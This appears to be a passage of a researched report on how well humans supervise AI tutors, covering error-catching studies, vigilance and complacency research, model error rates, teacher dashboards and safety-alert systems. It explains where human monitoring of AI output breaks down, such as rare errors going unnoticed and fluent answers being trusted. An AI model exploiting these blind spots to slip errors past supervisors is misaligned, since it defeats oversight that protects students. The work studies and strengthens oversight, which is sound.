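More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. If this holds for tutoring, a company can't assume that tutors will become good at catching errors just by using the AI more.

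Participants in the study may also have checked more carefully right after a visible failure. When the next task had a silent defect, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9.1%), perhaps because a single success was enough to make them relax. But the 11 cases came from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, though they call it suggestive, not conclusive. Overall, participants caught silent defects at about the same rate before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after seeing one (40%).

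Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice could explain some of this, as could the suspicion, which one participant mentioned in an interview, that the researchers were setting traps. A tutor approving ordinary messages seldom gets such feedback about the errors they let through.

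The 39% figure would be a poor forecast for AI tutors. The defects were in computer code, and two thirds of the tasks contained one, a far higher rate than any usable AI tutor would produce.

### Is there a test with teachers?

No one appears to have published an experiment that planted errors among an AI tutor's chat messages and counted how many the supervising tutors caught. The closest study is about grading. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was deliberately wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of its five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI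 system had.

A list next to the exercise showed which answers were right and wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. But many did not fully correct the proposed 5, which was three points too low. Teachers' grades were an average of 1.4 points away from the fair grade when the label named a colleague and 1.6 points away when it named an AI. After statistical adjustment, the AI label made that distance 22% larger. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

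So teachers left part of an obvious error uncorrected no matter who had made it, and somewhat more when they thought the overly strict grade came from an AI. The teachers who deferred most to the harsh AI grade were younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning", since these teachers are the most likely to promote AI in their schools.

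Each teacher in the experiment judged one exercise in an online survey, and no real student was affected. The experiment shows how a label changes one decision, but it can't be used to estimate what share of errors a tutor would catch while reading hundreds of drafts in an afternoon. Chat also differs from grading because a tutor has to respond within seconds, and the student may reply to an error before anyone notices it.

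Students are unlikely to catch the errors that supervisors miss. For *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025), Tiffany Li and her colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners had a textbook, a search engine, a button for reporting problems and a small bonus for reporting them. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some trusted the chatbot because it sounded confident. Others checked only when an answer conflicted with what they already knew, which is less likely to happen for a beginner.

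### When light checking makes sense

Approving most drafts after a quick look can be reasonable. If errors are rare and do little harm, careful checking is a poor use of a tutor's time. Suppose a thorough check adds 20 seconds per draft and catches every error. With an error rate of 0.14%, a tutor would spend about four hours on these checks for each error caught. At £35.29 an hour, the average rate for online tutors that Google and Eedi used in their cost estimates, that comes to about £140 per error. With an error rate of 1%, each error caught would take about 33 minutes and cost about £20.

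One of LearnLM's five errors was asking a student for "three numbers" when there were two. Few schools would pay £140 to prevent that, and the tutor could do more good by spending the four hours with students who are stuck. But £140 would be cheap for catching a draft that mishandles a message about self-harm.

People do adjust their checking in roughly this way. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom said they checked important work and accepted the rest. Some programmers in the main experiment likewise said they didn't look harder because the tasks didn't seem to matter much. This may have lowered the catch rate, but it would be unfair to call their choice negligence.

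Doctors and nurses who use AI to draft medical notes may be making similar choices. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, respondents reported verifying an average of 70% of the AI-drafted content. We can't tell from the survey whether they concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong or had become complacent. Those who trusted the AI more verified less, while those who had seen it make errors verified more. Both habits are sensible if trust follows the AI's actual reliability, but dangerous if people trust it only because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

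Selective checking works only if supervisors can tell which drafts need a closer look, and the experiments give little reason to think they can. The child with ketoacidosis needed urgent treatment, so a doctor who focused on the most serious messages should have been especially careful with that one, but three quarters of the doctors missed the error. The programmers' confidence didn't help them recognise which tasks needed more work, either.

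The harm from an error in tutoring is also easy to underestimate. In Li's experiment, learners who encountered chatbot errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners with an error-free chatbot. Li's team designed the errors to concern the topic the learners were practising, so most errors by an AI tutor would do less damage. But a false explanation of a new idea can harm a student's learning much more than a misquoted number can.

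A company can therefore defend light checking if it knows roughly how often its AI tutor is wrong and how much harm the errors do. The LearnLM audit can't establish the error rate, but Eedi's platform recorded every draft, so independent reviewers could still check a random sample of the ones supervisors approved unchanged.

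## Why does attention fall when the AI is usually right?

A tutor who means to read every draft carefully will struggle to keep it up if almost every draft is fine. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since the Second World War, mostly in people watching radar screens, cockpit instruments and X-ray images. They found four causes. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. They turn to other tasks when a machine seems to be working well. They stop searching too soon when there is seldom anything to find. And when a machine does the work, they lose track of the situation and eventually lose the skill to deal with it. A rest break may help someone who has been watching for too long, but it won't help a tutor who is out of practice at diagnosing misconceptions.

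### Long watches

British airborne radar observers spent long wartime flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarine blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He tested people on a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, and published the results in 1948. Participants watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

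Later researchers found the same vigilance decrement in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, so all of it can happen within one school lesson.

When people watch for rare signals, they often miss more of them over time because they become more reluctant to report them, not because they become drowsy and stop seeing them. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity (d′), which is how well they can tell signals from everything else, from their criterion (β), which is how much evidence they require before reporting a signal. With a β of 10, what the observer sees must be ten times as likely to come from a signal as from a harmless event. In a substantial number of vigilance experiments, sensitivity held up during the watch but the criterion rose, perhaps because the observers had learned how rare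 signals were.

Such reluctance can be logical. An observer who wants to minimize mistakes, and considers misses and false alarms equally bad, should set β at (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of events that are signals. β should be 1 if half of the drafts a tutor reads contain an error, and 99 if one in 100 does. The table shows the standard theory's predictions for a hypothetical tutor with a d′ of 2 who reads 1,000 drafts, ten of which contain an error.

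| | β = 99 (a miss is as bad as a false alarm) | β = 1 (a miss is 99 times as bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Good drafts questioned, out of 990 | 0 or 1 | 157 |

With a strict criterion (β = 99), the tutor makes about ten mistakes in all, compared with about 159 when β is 1, but nine out of ten errors in the drafts reach students. To catch eight of the ten, the tutor would have to take a second look at 157 good drafts, and few people would keep doing that all afternoon.

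Sensitivity itself seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast pace or a need to hold information in memory. Checking a draft against something the student wrote six messages earlier might be such a task.

### Reliable machines and competing tasks

Mackworth's participants had only one task, but a pilot has several and may leave one to a machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system detected only some of the malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the rest.

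For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the automation missed. So the decline depended on more than how good the automation was. People seem to have stayed more watchful when its performance kept changing.

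In a second comparison, participants had no steering or fuel to manage and only monitored the system. They detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. A tutor who reads the drafts in a single chat is in a similar position. The tutors in Google and Eedi's simulation, who handled several chats at once, were closer to the pilots, and so is a teacher who glances at a dashboard while running a class.

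Complacency is hard to tell apart from automation bias. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated them as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. A tutor who approves a bad draft may show both, by checking too little and relying on the draft instead.

According to the review, as summarised in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), experts also miss what an imperfect aid fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. Neither training nor instructions have prevented this. Expertise can still help, as it did for the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, but a company can't assume that teachers will check properly just because they are qualified or have been told to.

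Text from a language model may make the problem worse. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that people take a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Parasuraman's participants did not face this kind of persuasion, because a faulty pressure gauge shows a wrong reading without a friendly, well-organised explanation. People also agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, as tutors do when they review an AI's draft. And users of AI agents who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which several writers call approval fatigue.

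### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists face a slightly different task from people in vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are brief, so an observer who looks away misses them, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Both situations occur in AI tutoring. Like an X-ray, a draft that needs approval stays on the screen until the tutor deals with it. Messages on a live dashboard keep coming, and a teacher who looks away may not see one until the student has already read it.

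People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study of artificial baggage screening by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews later studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and found that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

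The screeners still missed fewer targets in total when targets were rare. In 1,000 bags, they would miss 35 of 500 targets at a 7% miss rate, and three of ten targets at a 30% miss rate. Misses became about 12 times rarer when targets became 50 times rarer. If human tutors behave like these screeners, fewer errors will reach students when an AI tutor improves, but the drop will be smaller than the drop in the AI's own error rate.

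The usual explanation is that people stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how searchers who rarely find anything inspect less of the image before deciding it is clear. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists give this some support, because in more than a third of missed cancers the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer.

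Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a more hopeful account in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They found that people searching for rare targets get into the habit of answering quickly, and that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if given the chance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this kind of bias as the cause of misses in some circumstances. Haste may explain why a tutor would approve a draft with a stray Chinese word in it. It explains the misquoted answers in the LearnLM trial less well, because a tutor who never looked at what the student chose would have no reason to correct the draft a second later.

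Detection gets even worse when targets are extremely rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports a logarithmic relationship between how often a target appears and how often people detect it, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. The rarest items had "catastrophically low detection rates". Seriously harmful messages from an AI tutor are probably this rare, since the audit of the LearnLM trial found none among the drafts that tutors changed.

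### Losing track and losing skill

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work or know about its current state, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they are most needed. Operators can lose track of a situation within minutes, though their skills take months to fade.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the faster loss in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with advice from a computer program (an expert system) until it failed. After the failure, those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. Their grasp depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. People who passively take in what a machine does know less about it than people who do part of the work themselves.

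It therefore matters which parts of a task a person still does. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* divides control tasks into monitoring, generating options, choosing among them and carrying out the choice. LearnLM generates an option and in effect chooses it, whereas Tutor CoPilot leaves the choice to the tutor. Evidence from Endsley and Kiris suggests that a tutor using Tutor CoPilot should find it easier than one supervising LearnLM to take over a conversation that is going wrong. Someone who has approved seven of LearnLM's questions without following the student's reasoning may have to reread the whole chat before writing the eighth message.

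There is some evidence for the slower loss from hospitals. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Gan and Gan discuss a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed several centres as they introduced AI that helps to spot these growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

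This is worrying because these doctors were specialists doing ordinary work on real patients. But the study was observational. Gan and Gan note that the patients may have changed, or the doctors may have made less effort in procedures without the AI, and either could look like a loss of skill. In a related study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Similarly, whether a teacher has personally worked through a student's mistakes this month may matter more than 20 years in the classroom.

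A loss of skill can also result from a sensible decision. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, and which must decide how much practice to pay for. With a better checker, each hour of human practice prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less of it. In one example with invented numbers, staff with the best checker detect 99.3% of errors while it works, and staff with the weakest detect 86.8%. When the checker first breaks down, staff who had the best one detect only 21.5%, while those who had the weakest detect 75.0%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the loss of skill occurs without anyone being lazy or overconfident.

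Supervising an AI tutor does not necessarily erode teaching skill. Tutors in the LearnLM trial still wrote all the messages in some of their chats, which kept them in practice, and some said they had learned from the AI's approach. But the trial was unlikely to show a loss of skill, because it lasted only seven weeks and included so much tutoring without AI. The risk is greater for people who only approve drafts, and greatest for new tutors who have never taught without AI drafts.

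### Is it a mistake to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even with the best possible schedule of glances, some signals will come and go while they are looking elsewhere. A missed signal therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

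*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests for complacency in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas someone growing complacent should get worse. So at least some of what researchers have called complacency may be people still learning how to divide their attention.

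The objection is strong in tutoring. Suppose a tutor takes ten seconds to check a draft. If one draft in 20 contains an error, the tutor meets an error for every 200 seconds of checking. If one in 1,000 does, it takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, so an equally careful tutor needs 50 times as long to find each error. If the tutor notices only half of the errors, the time per error caught doubles to more than five and a half hours.

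In general, a check is worth making if

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × harm from the error > cost of the check

The weakness of the objection is that checking takes the supervisor's time or the company's money, while the student is the one who learns something false if an error gets through. At about £35 an hour, a ten-second check costs about 10p. Suppose that an error does £20 worth of harm to a student and that a check always catches it. Checking is then worthwhile if at least one draft in about 200 contains an error. Now suppose that the supervisor feels only a tenth of that harm, through complaints or a bad conscience. For the supervisor, checking is worthwhile only if at least one draft in about 20 contains an error.

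Between those two error rates, skimming is efficient for the supervisor but leaves the student worse off. Moray and Inagaki are right that this is a poor reason to blame the supervisor, but it shouldn't reassure parents either. Many tutors give harm to the student far more than a tenth of its full weight, and a parent checking a child's homework chat may give it full weight. But an employer who pays by the session, or asks each tutor to handle more chats, gives tutors more reason to skim.

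### From dials to conversations

Reading a student's chat is more interesting than watching a pointer, but it's unclear from the research whether that helps people stay attentive. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes conflicting results for complex tasks. When observers had to monitor three displays, their performance began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Making a task more mentally demanding seems to help only up to a fairly low level of demand, beyond which performance again declines over time.

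Pace is less of a problem for tutors. People miss more signals when events come faster, even if the same share of events are signals. The experiments in the chapter used rates such as five events a minute for a slow task and 30 for a fast one. Tutors working at full capacity in Google and Eedi's simulation spent about 11 seconds on each draft. That is between five and six drafts a minute, near the slow end.

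The tutors in the LearnLM trial also had a reason to step in every few messages, which probably kept them reading. Drafts that pushed a student too hard or used too many emojis were common, but known factual errors were very rare. The research on rare targets suggests that people can stay good at finding common problems while missing rare ones.

Practice may widen that gap. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, participants practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable through the session. Performance declined only in tasks that still took deliberate effort. An experienced tutor may well notice a clumsy tone automatically, but must deliberately compare "you said 2" with the student's actual answer every time.

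Tutors also have reasons to be careful that laboratory participants lack. They work with a real student, whom they may know and who can send a puzzled reply within seconds of a bad message. But laboratory sessions rarely last more than a few hours, while a tutor may supervise the same AI for a year. Tutors' early experience with the AI could affect how they check it later. In several vigilance experiments, people who began with frequent signals later detected more than people who began with rare ones, regardless of the later rate. A tutor whose first month with an AI goes smoothly may keep the same checking habits the next month.

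### How often is "usually"?

All of this depends on how often the AI is wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. The questions come in families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers estimated how often each model answers a question correctly on one try, and how often it gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of a family's four questions four times.

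| Model | One try at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, a smaller model) | 74.8% | 25.6% |

These error rates don't show how often AI tutors make mistakes, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had failed. Also, 58% of the final questions include an image, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading one. The best models did better on text alone. A tutor that explains fractions in words, with the correct answer in its instructions, should make far fewer mistakes.

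A supervisor can learn more from the pattern of failures than from their number. If every try at every question were equally likely to fail, a model with 95.6% accuracy would get all 16 tries right only 49% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so 80.5% of the time, so its errors cluster on particular questions. Those questions are hard to predict, because among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. When one of these models made a mistake in a family, it usually still answered three of the four questions correctly on every try. A tutor can therefore watch the AI solve three similar problems and get no warning that it will fail the fourth.

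Wrong answers also often look nearly right. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single faulty element. The models usually didn't signal doubt, either. Anthropic's models signalled it in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, according to another AI model that labelled the responses.

A company's choice of settings can matter as much as its choice of model. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason less before answering, its score for getting all 16 tries right on mathematical and rule-following questions dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%. Shorter reasoning usually means faster and cheaper replies, which suits a live chat with an impatient teenager. A supervisor who had judged the model on its slower setting would then trust it too much on the faster one.

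People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people tried one question from each family without a calculator or other tools, typically taking about a minute, and got 90.8% right. That figure excludes questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. A tutor with 11 seconds to work out the answer from scratch may be wrong more often than the AI, and could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

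But people and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. In the researchers' initial, wider set of questions, people did best on images and worst on mathematics, logic and language, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. So a tutor is well placed to notice when the AI has misread a graph or a photographed worksheet, if the review screen shows the picture beside the draft.

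## Can a teacher follow what a whole class is asking an AI tutor?

Unlike a tutor who approves each of an AI's drafts, a teacher whose whole class is chatting with an AI tutor can't keep up with every message, because 30 students and a chatbot produce text much faster than one person can read it. School products therefore offer summaries, labels and alerts along with the chats. How much the teacher learns depends on what the software picks out and how often the teacher looks.

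### What the products show

Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, keeps full transcripts. Khan Academy's *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?* explains that a teacher chooses a student from the roster, opens a tab and clicks on a past conversation. Opening one chat for each student in a class of 30 therefore takes 90 clicks. A red notice marks chats that the moderation system flagged, and the teacher gets an email about them. Khan Academy also has a quicker tool that lists the topics a student discussed, such as spider legs or multiplication, but the list doesn't show whether the AI explained them correctly.

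SchoolAI built its dashboard for use during the lesson. SchoolAI's *Your Guide to Mission Control* describes a Class Mastery Score from 1 to 4 above a list of students. Next to each name, the teacher sees colour-coded ratings, the step the student has reached and an AI-written label such as "Curious" or "Struggling". The class score leaves out students who haven't started, so if ten students earn a 4 and 20 have done nothing, the class gets a 4. The list shows those 20 in grey, so a teacher who checks it won't be misled. A harder problem is that an AI also makes the ratings. If the AI tutor teaches a student something false, the software that rates the student might make the same mistake and colour them green for "Proficient".

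Google gives administrators much more access than teachers. In May 2025, Google (2025) let administrators at more schools use an archive called Vault to search the prompts and responses in its Gemini app by user and date. They can also retrieve temporary chats, which don't appear in the student's own history, according to Google's June *Launch Guide* (2026). Teachers can check whether a student has opened an assigned notebook or started a conversation with it, as eWeek's *Gemini Study Notebooks Are Coming to Google Classroom* reports. At a trade show in January, Google (2026) promised that teachers would "soon" see insights into how students use these tools, and "soon" was still the wording in the June guide. Administrators can see the *AI Transparency Dashboard* from Securly, which sells monitoring software to schools, but a school has to contact the company's support team to give teachers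 access.

SchoolAI advertises that "every conversation is visible to educators". Its documentation supports this, but a teacher can have access to a conversation and never read it.

### How often do teachers look?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often teachers open their students' AI chats. Two large studies of usage logs measured other things.

*Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,891 teachers in Washington State during the last four months of 2025. The teachers used Colleague AI, a platform with tools for planning, grading and student chats. Lesson planning made up 60% to 99% of use in every district. The study measured teachers' own exchanges with the AI in sessions, minutes, conversations and messages, so its figures don't include time teachers spent reading students' chats.

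The other study covered more than 9,000 US teachers who used SchoolAI early in the 2024–25 school year. SchoolAI reports that these teachers spent 23% of their time on the platform with student-facing chatbots. But the study's chart of *Teacher's Platform Time Allocation by Tool* puts all of that time in one category, which presumably includes both setting up the chatbots and watching students use them. The SCALE Initiative's *Stanford Study Reveals AI's Growing Place In K–12 Classrooms* reports that the researchers tracked every teacher action on the platform, so they or the company could probably work out how many chats teachers opened.

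Some indirect evidence suggests that a teacher's attention matters. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade et al., 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI with 21 teachers. Teachers reported that when they were less involved during the chats, students were more likely to treat the AI as entertainment or stop taking part. Four of the nine researchers work for the company behind Colleague AI.

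Teachers also seem to want dashboards mainly to track students' progress, rather than to catch the AI's mistakes. In interviews for *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), one wanted to see which students were ahead, behind or struggling, and another wanted to know "where my students are at in their content knowledge". They wanted this without constant monitoring or too much information. A dashboard like this could be very useful for teaching but do little to check the AI.

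### The reading load

Suppose 30 students each have 20 exchanges with an AI tutor in a 40-minute lesson, where an exchange is one message from the student and the AI's reply. The class produces 600 exchanges, which take 100 minutes to read at ten seconds each. A teacher who did nothing but read during the lesson would get through 240 of them, or 40%. A teacher with five such classes a day would need more than eight hours to read everything.

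Ten seconds is probably too short to read an exchange. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 40 words in that time, and teachers in the Colleague AI pilot complained that the AI's replies were too long. But 20 exchanges per student may be too many. A typical chat in the LearnLM trial had about eight turns. One such chat per student would give the teacher 240 exchanges to read, which at ten seconds each would take the whole 40-minute lesson.

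Actual use can be far lower. The SCALE Initiative's *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* reports on two trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school students. Schools expected each student to use it for at least an hour a week, but average use was just over two minutes in one district and just over five in the other. At the pace assumed above, a class of 30 using the tutor for five minutes each per week would have 75 exchanges. A teacher could read those in under 13 minutes, but couldn't read every exchange if students used the tutor as much as the school hopes.

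In ten minutes, a teacher could also read a random sample of 60 of the 600 exchanges. If the AI often makes the same mistake, such as giving away the answer once to every student, the sample has about a 96% chance of including an example. If only one exchange contains a dangerous reply, the chance of finding it is 10%. Sampling is a good way to learn how the AI usually behaves, but it leaves 90% of the exchanges unread, and NSSA advises schools to consider "the depth of unmonitored interaction" before they let students use AI directly.

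### How many students can one person handle?

Engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted one person to control several robots. Fan-out is their term for the number of robots one operator can manage. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it back on course.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

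If a student can work with the AI tutor for 60 seconds before needing the teacher, and the teacher needs 15 seconds to help, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. While one student works alone for a minute, the teacher has time for four others. For the teacher to manage 30 students at 15 seconds each, each student must be able to work alone for 29 × 15 = 435 seconds, or a little over seven minutes.

Seven minutes seems realistic for a student practising fractions with a decent AI tutor. But the formula is optimistic because it assumes that the teacher knows at once who needs help, loses no time moving between students and never has two students in trouble at the same moment. It also suits slow problems, such as a student drifting off task, better than sudden ones, such as a harmful reply from the AI.

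Google and Eedi's simulation is a rough test of fan-out for people who approve every message. Tutors handled an average of 2.3 chats at once on their own and 3.5 with LearnLM's drafts. Other tutors, playing students, started a new chat every minute until the tutor being tested pressed a "HELP" button or a "student" noticed more than a minute of inactivity. The researchers then counted the open chats. Because the count was taken when tutors could no longer cope, the averages are higher than the number of chats they could handle comfortably.

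*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* estimates from these figures that supervising LearnLM raised a tutor's output from 35.4 to 41.2 chats an hour. Tutors had 52% more chats open, but output rose only 16% because supervised chats lasted longer. The estimated cost per chat fell from about £1.00 to £0.86. Both estimates assume that a tutor can work at breaking point for a full hour. The paper calls the exercise post hoc and says the trial itself could not measure efficiency, since tutors switched between supervising and tutoring within the same hour. The simulation also did not measure whether tutors missed more errors as the number of chats grew.

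If each tutor handles 3.5 chats, a class of 30 would need eight or nine tutors to approve every message. One teacher overseeing the same class would have to let most messages through unread.

### Summaries in place of chats

Summaries considerably reduce how much a teacher has to read. A teacher who spends 20 seconds on the summary of each student's chat can cover a class of 30 in ten minutes. Teachers in the Colleague AI pilot rated more than 140 such summaries, and the results, reported in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, were fairly good. Half of the summaries needed no changes on any of five criteria, and only four had several problems on more than one criterion. About two thirds needed no changes for accuracy.

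By that measure, about ten of 30 summaries would contain at least a minor inaccuracy. The teacher can't tell which ten without opening the chats, which the summaries were meant to make unnecessary. The software also tended to wrongly report curious students who spent their time testing what the AI could do as less engaged and in need of extra academic support. A teacher who knows the student will probably recognize the mistake, but a substitute teacher may not.

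Summaries also have to include the right things. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,479 chats between students and Colleague AI. A language model classified the chats, and people checked a portion of its work. The model rated 71% of the chats as fully on track and fewer than 1% as substantially off track. Yet in 38% of the chats, students did less demanding thinking than the teacher had planned. Software that alerted teachers only to substantially off-track chats would have flagged fewer than 15 and missed most of the roughly 560 in which students' thinking was less demanding than planned.

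Teachers could partly prevent this in advance. When they instructed the AI not to give direct answers, it gave final answers 8.5 percentage points less often. One instruction applies to all 30 conversations, whereas a teacher who notices the problem on a dashboard has to deal with it student by student.

### What a flag can tell a teacher

With flags, a teacher doesn't have to read anything until the software detects a problem. MagicSchool, another company that supplies schools with AI tools, uses two kinds. Its *Student Moderations* lists self-harm, violence and emotional distress as grounds for an urgent alert. The less serious kind includes hate speech, asking the AI to do an assignment, and gibberish. The software uses context, so neither an essay about suicide in a novel nor "this homework is killing me" should trigger an alert.

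All of these categories concern what the student writes, so a teacher who relies on flags supervises the students much more than the AI.

Flagging software also produces false alarms, and a larger share of alerts are false when the danger is rare. Suppose five of a school's 1,000 students are in danger. The software flags 80% of the students in danger and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995. It produces four true alerts and about 20 false ones, and it misses one student in danger. Its alert precision, the share of alerts that are true, is only about 17% because there are so many more safe students than students in danger.

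A company can make its software more or less sensitive. The table shows the original example and two invented alternatives for the same school.

| Setting | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | False alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: flags all students in danger and 6% of the rest | 5 | 0 | 60 | 8% |
| Original: flags 80% and 2% | 4 | 1 | 20 | 17% |
| Strict: flags 60% and 0.5% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 38% |

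If staff need ten minutes to look into each alert, the cautious setting takes them almost 11 hours and the strict one less than an hour and a half. Finding two more children in danger is well worth the extra time, but only if staff still take the 65th alert as seriously as the first.

Companies disagree about how many false alarms to accept. SchoolAI's *Student Safety* calls its system "intentionally cautious" and tells teachers to expect some alerts to be harmless. MagicSchool worries more about false alarms. Its data scientist Chris Rohlfs argues in Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations* that educators stop taking alerts seriously if too many concern normal content. He says a new filter built on Anthropic's Claude has cut incorrect flags in key categories to a third, so teachers can now trust an alert.

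The interview gives no absolute rate of false alerts, so it's impossible to judge whether that trust is justified. MagicSchool checks up to 10 million student messages a month for some 13,000 schools and districts. If one message in 1,000 caused a false alert, each school or district would get less than one a month on average, but if one in 100 did, each would get about eight. A threefold improvement could have led to either rate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story because it sells the model that does the checking.

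Someone must also be available to respond to alerts. If a teacher leaves a MagicSchool room open at night, students can use it then, and the alerts go out at night too. SchoolAI lets administrators limit its student assistant to certain hours so that no alert goes unattended. But with such a limit, a student who is upset at 11 p.m. can't use the school's chatbot and may turn to one that no school monitors.

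### Alerts in practice

Schools used such alerts before AI tutors became common. Gaggle, a widely used monitoring program, scans what students write and store in their school accounts. Lawrence Public Schools in Kansas told families that Gaggle combines AI with trained safety experts and alerts administrators to signs of self-harm, bullying, violence and other dangers.

The Lawrence Journal-World reported that administrators in Lawrence received nearly 190 alerts within weeks of the launch, many of them outside school hours. The superintendent and a school board member said that staff had been overwhelmed and blamed a lack of training. Training can help staff deal with alerts, but it doesn't reduce the number that arrive outside school hours.

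Students complained too, alleging that Gaggle had flagged harmless schoolwork, according to the AI Incident Database's *Lawrence Public Schools (USD 497) students*. Current and former students brought a federal civil rights lawsuit. By October 2025 the district had replaced Gaggle with what The Lawrence Times called a "seemingly similar" AI tool, so it evidently still wanted automated monitoring.

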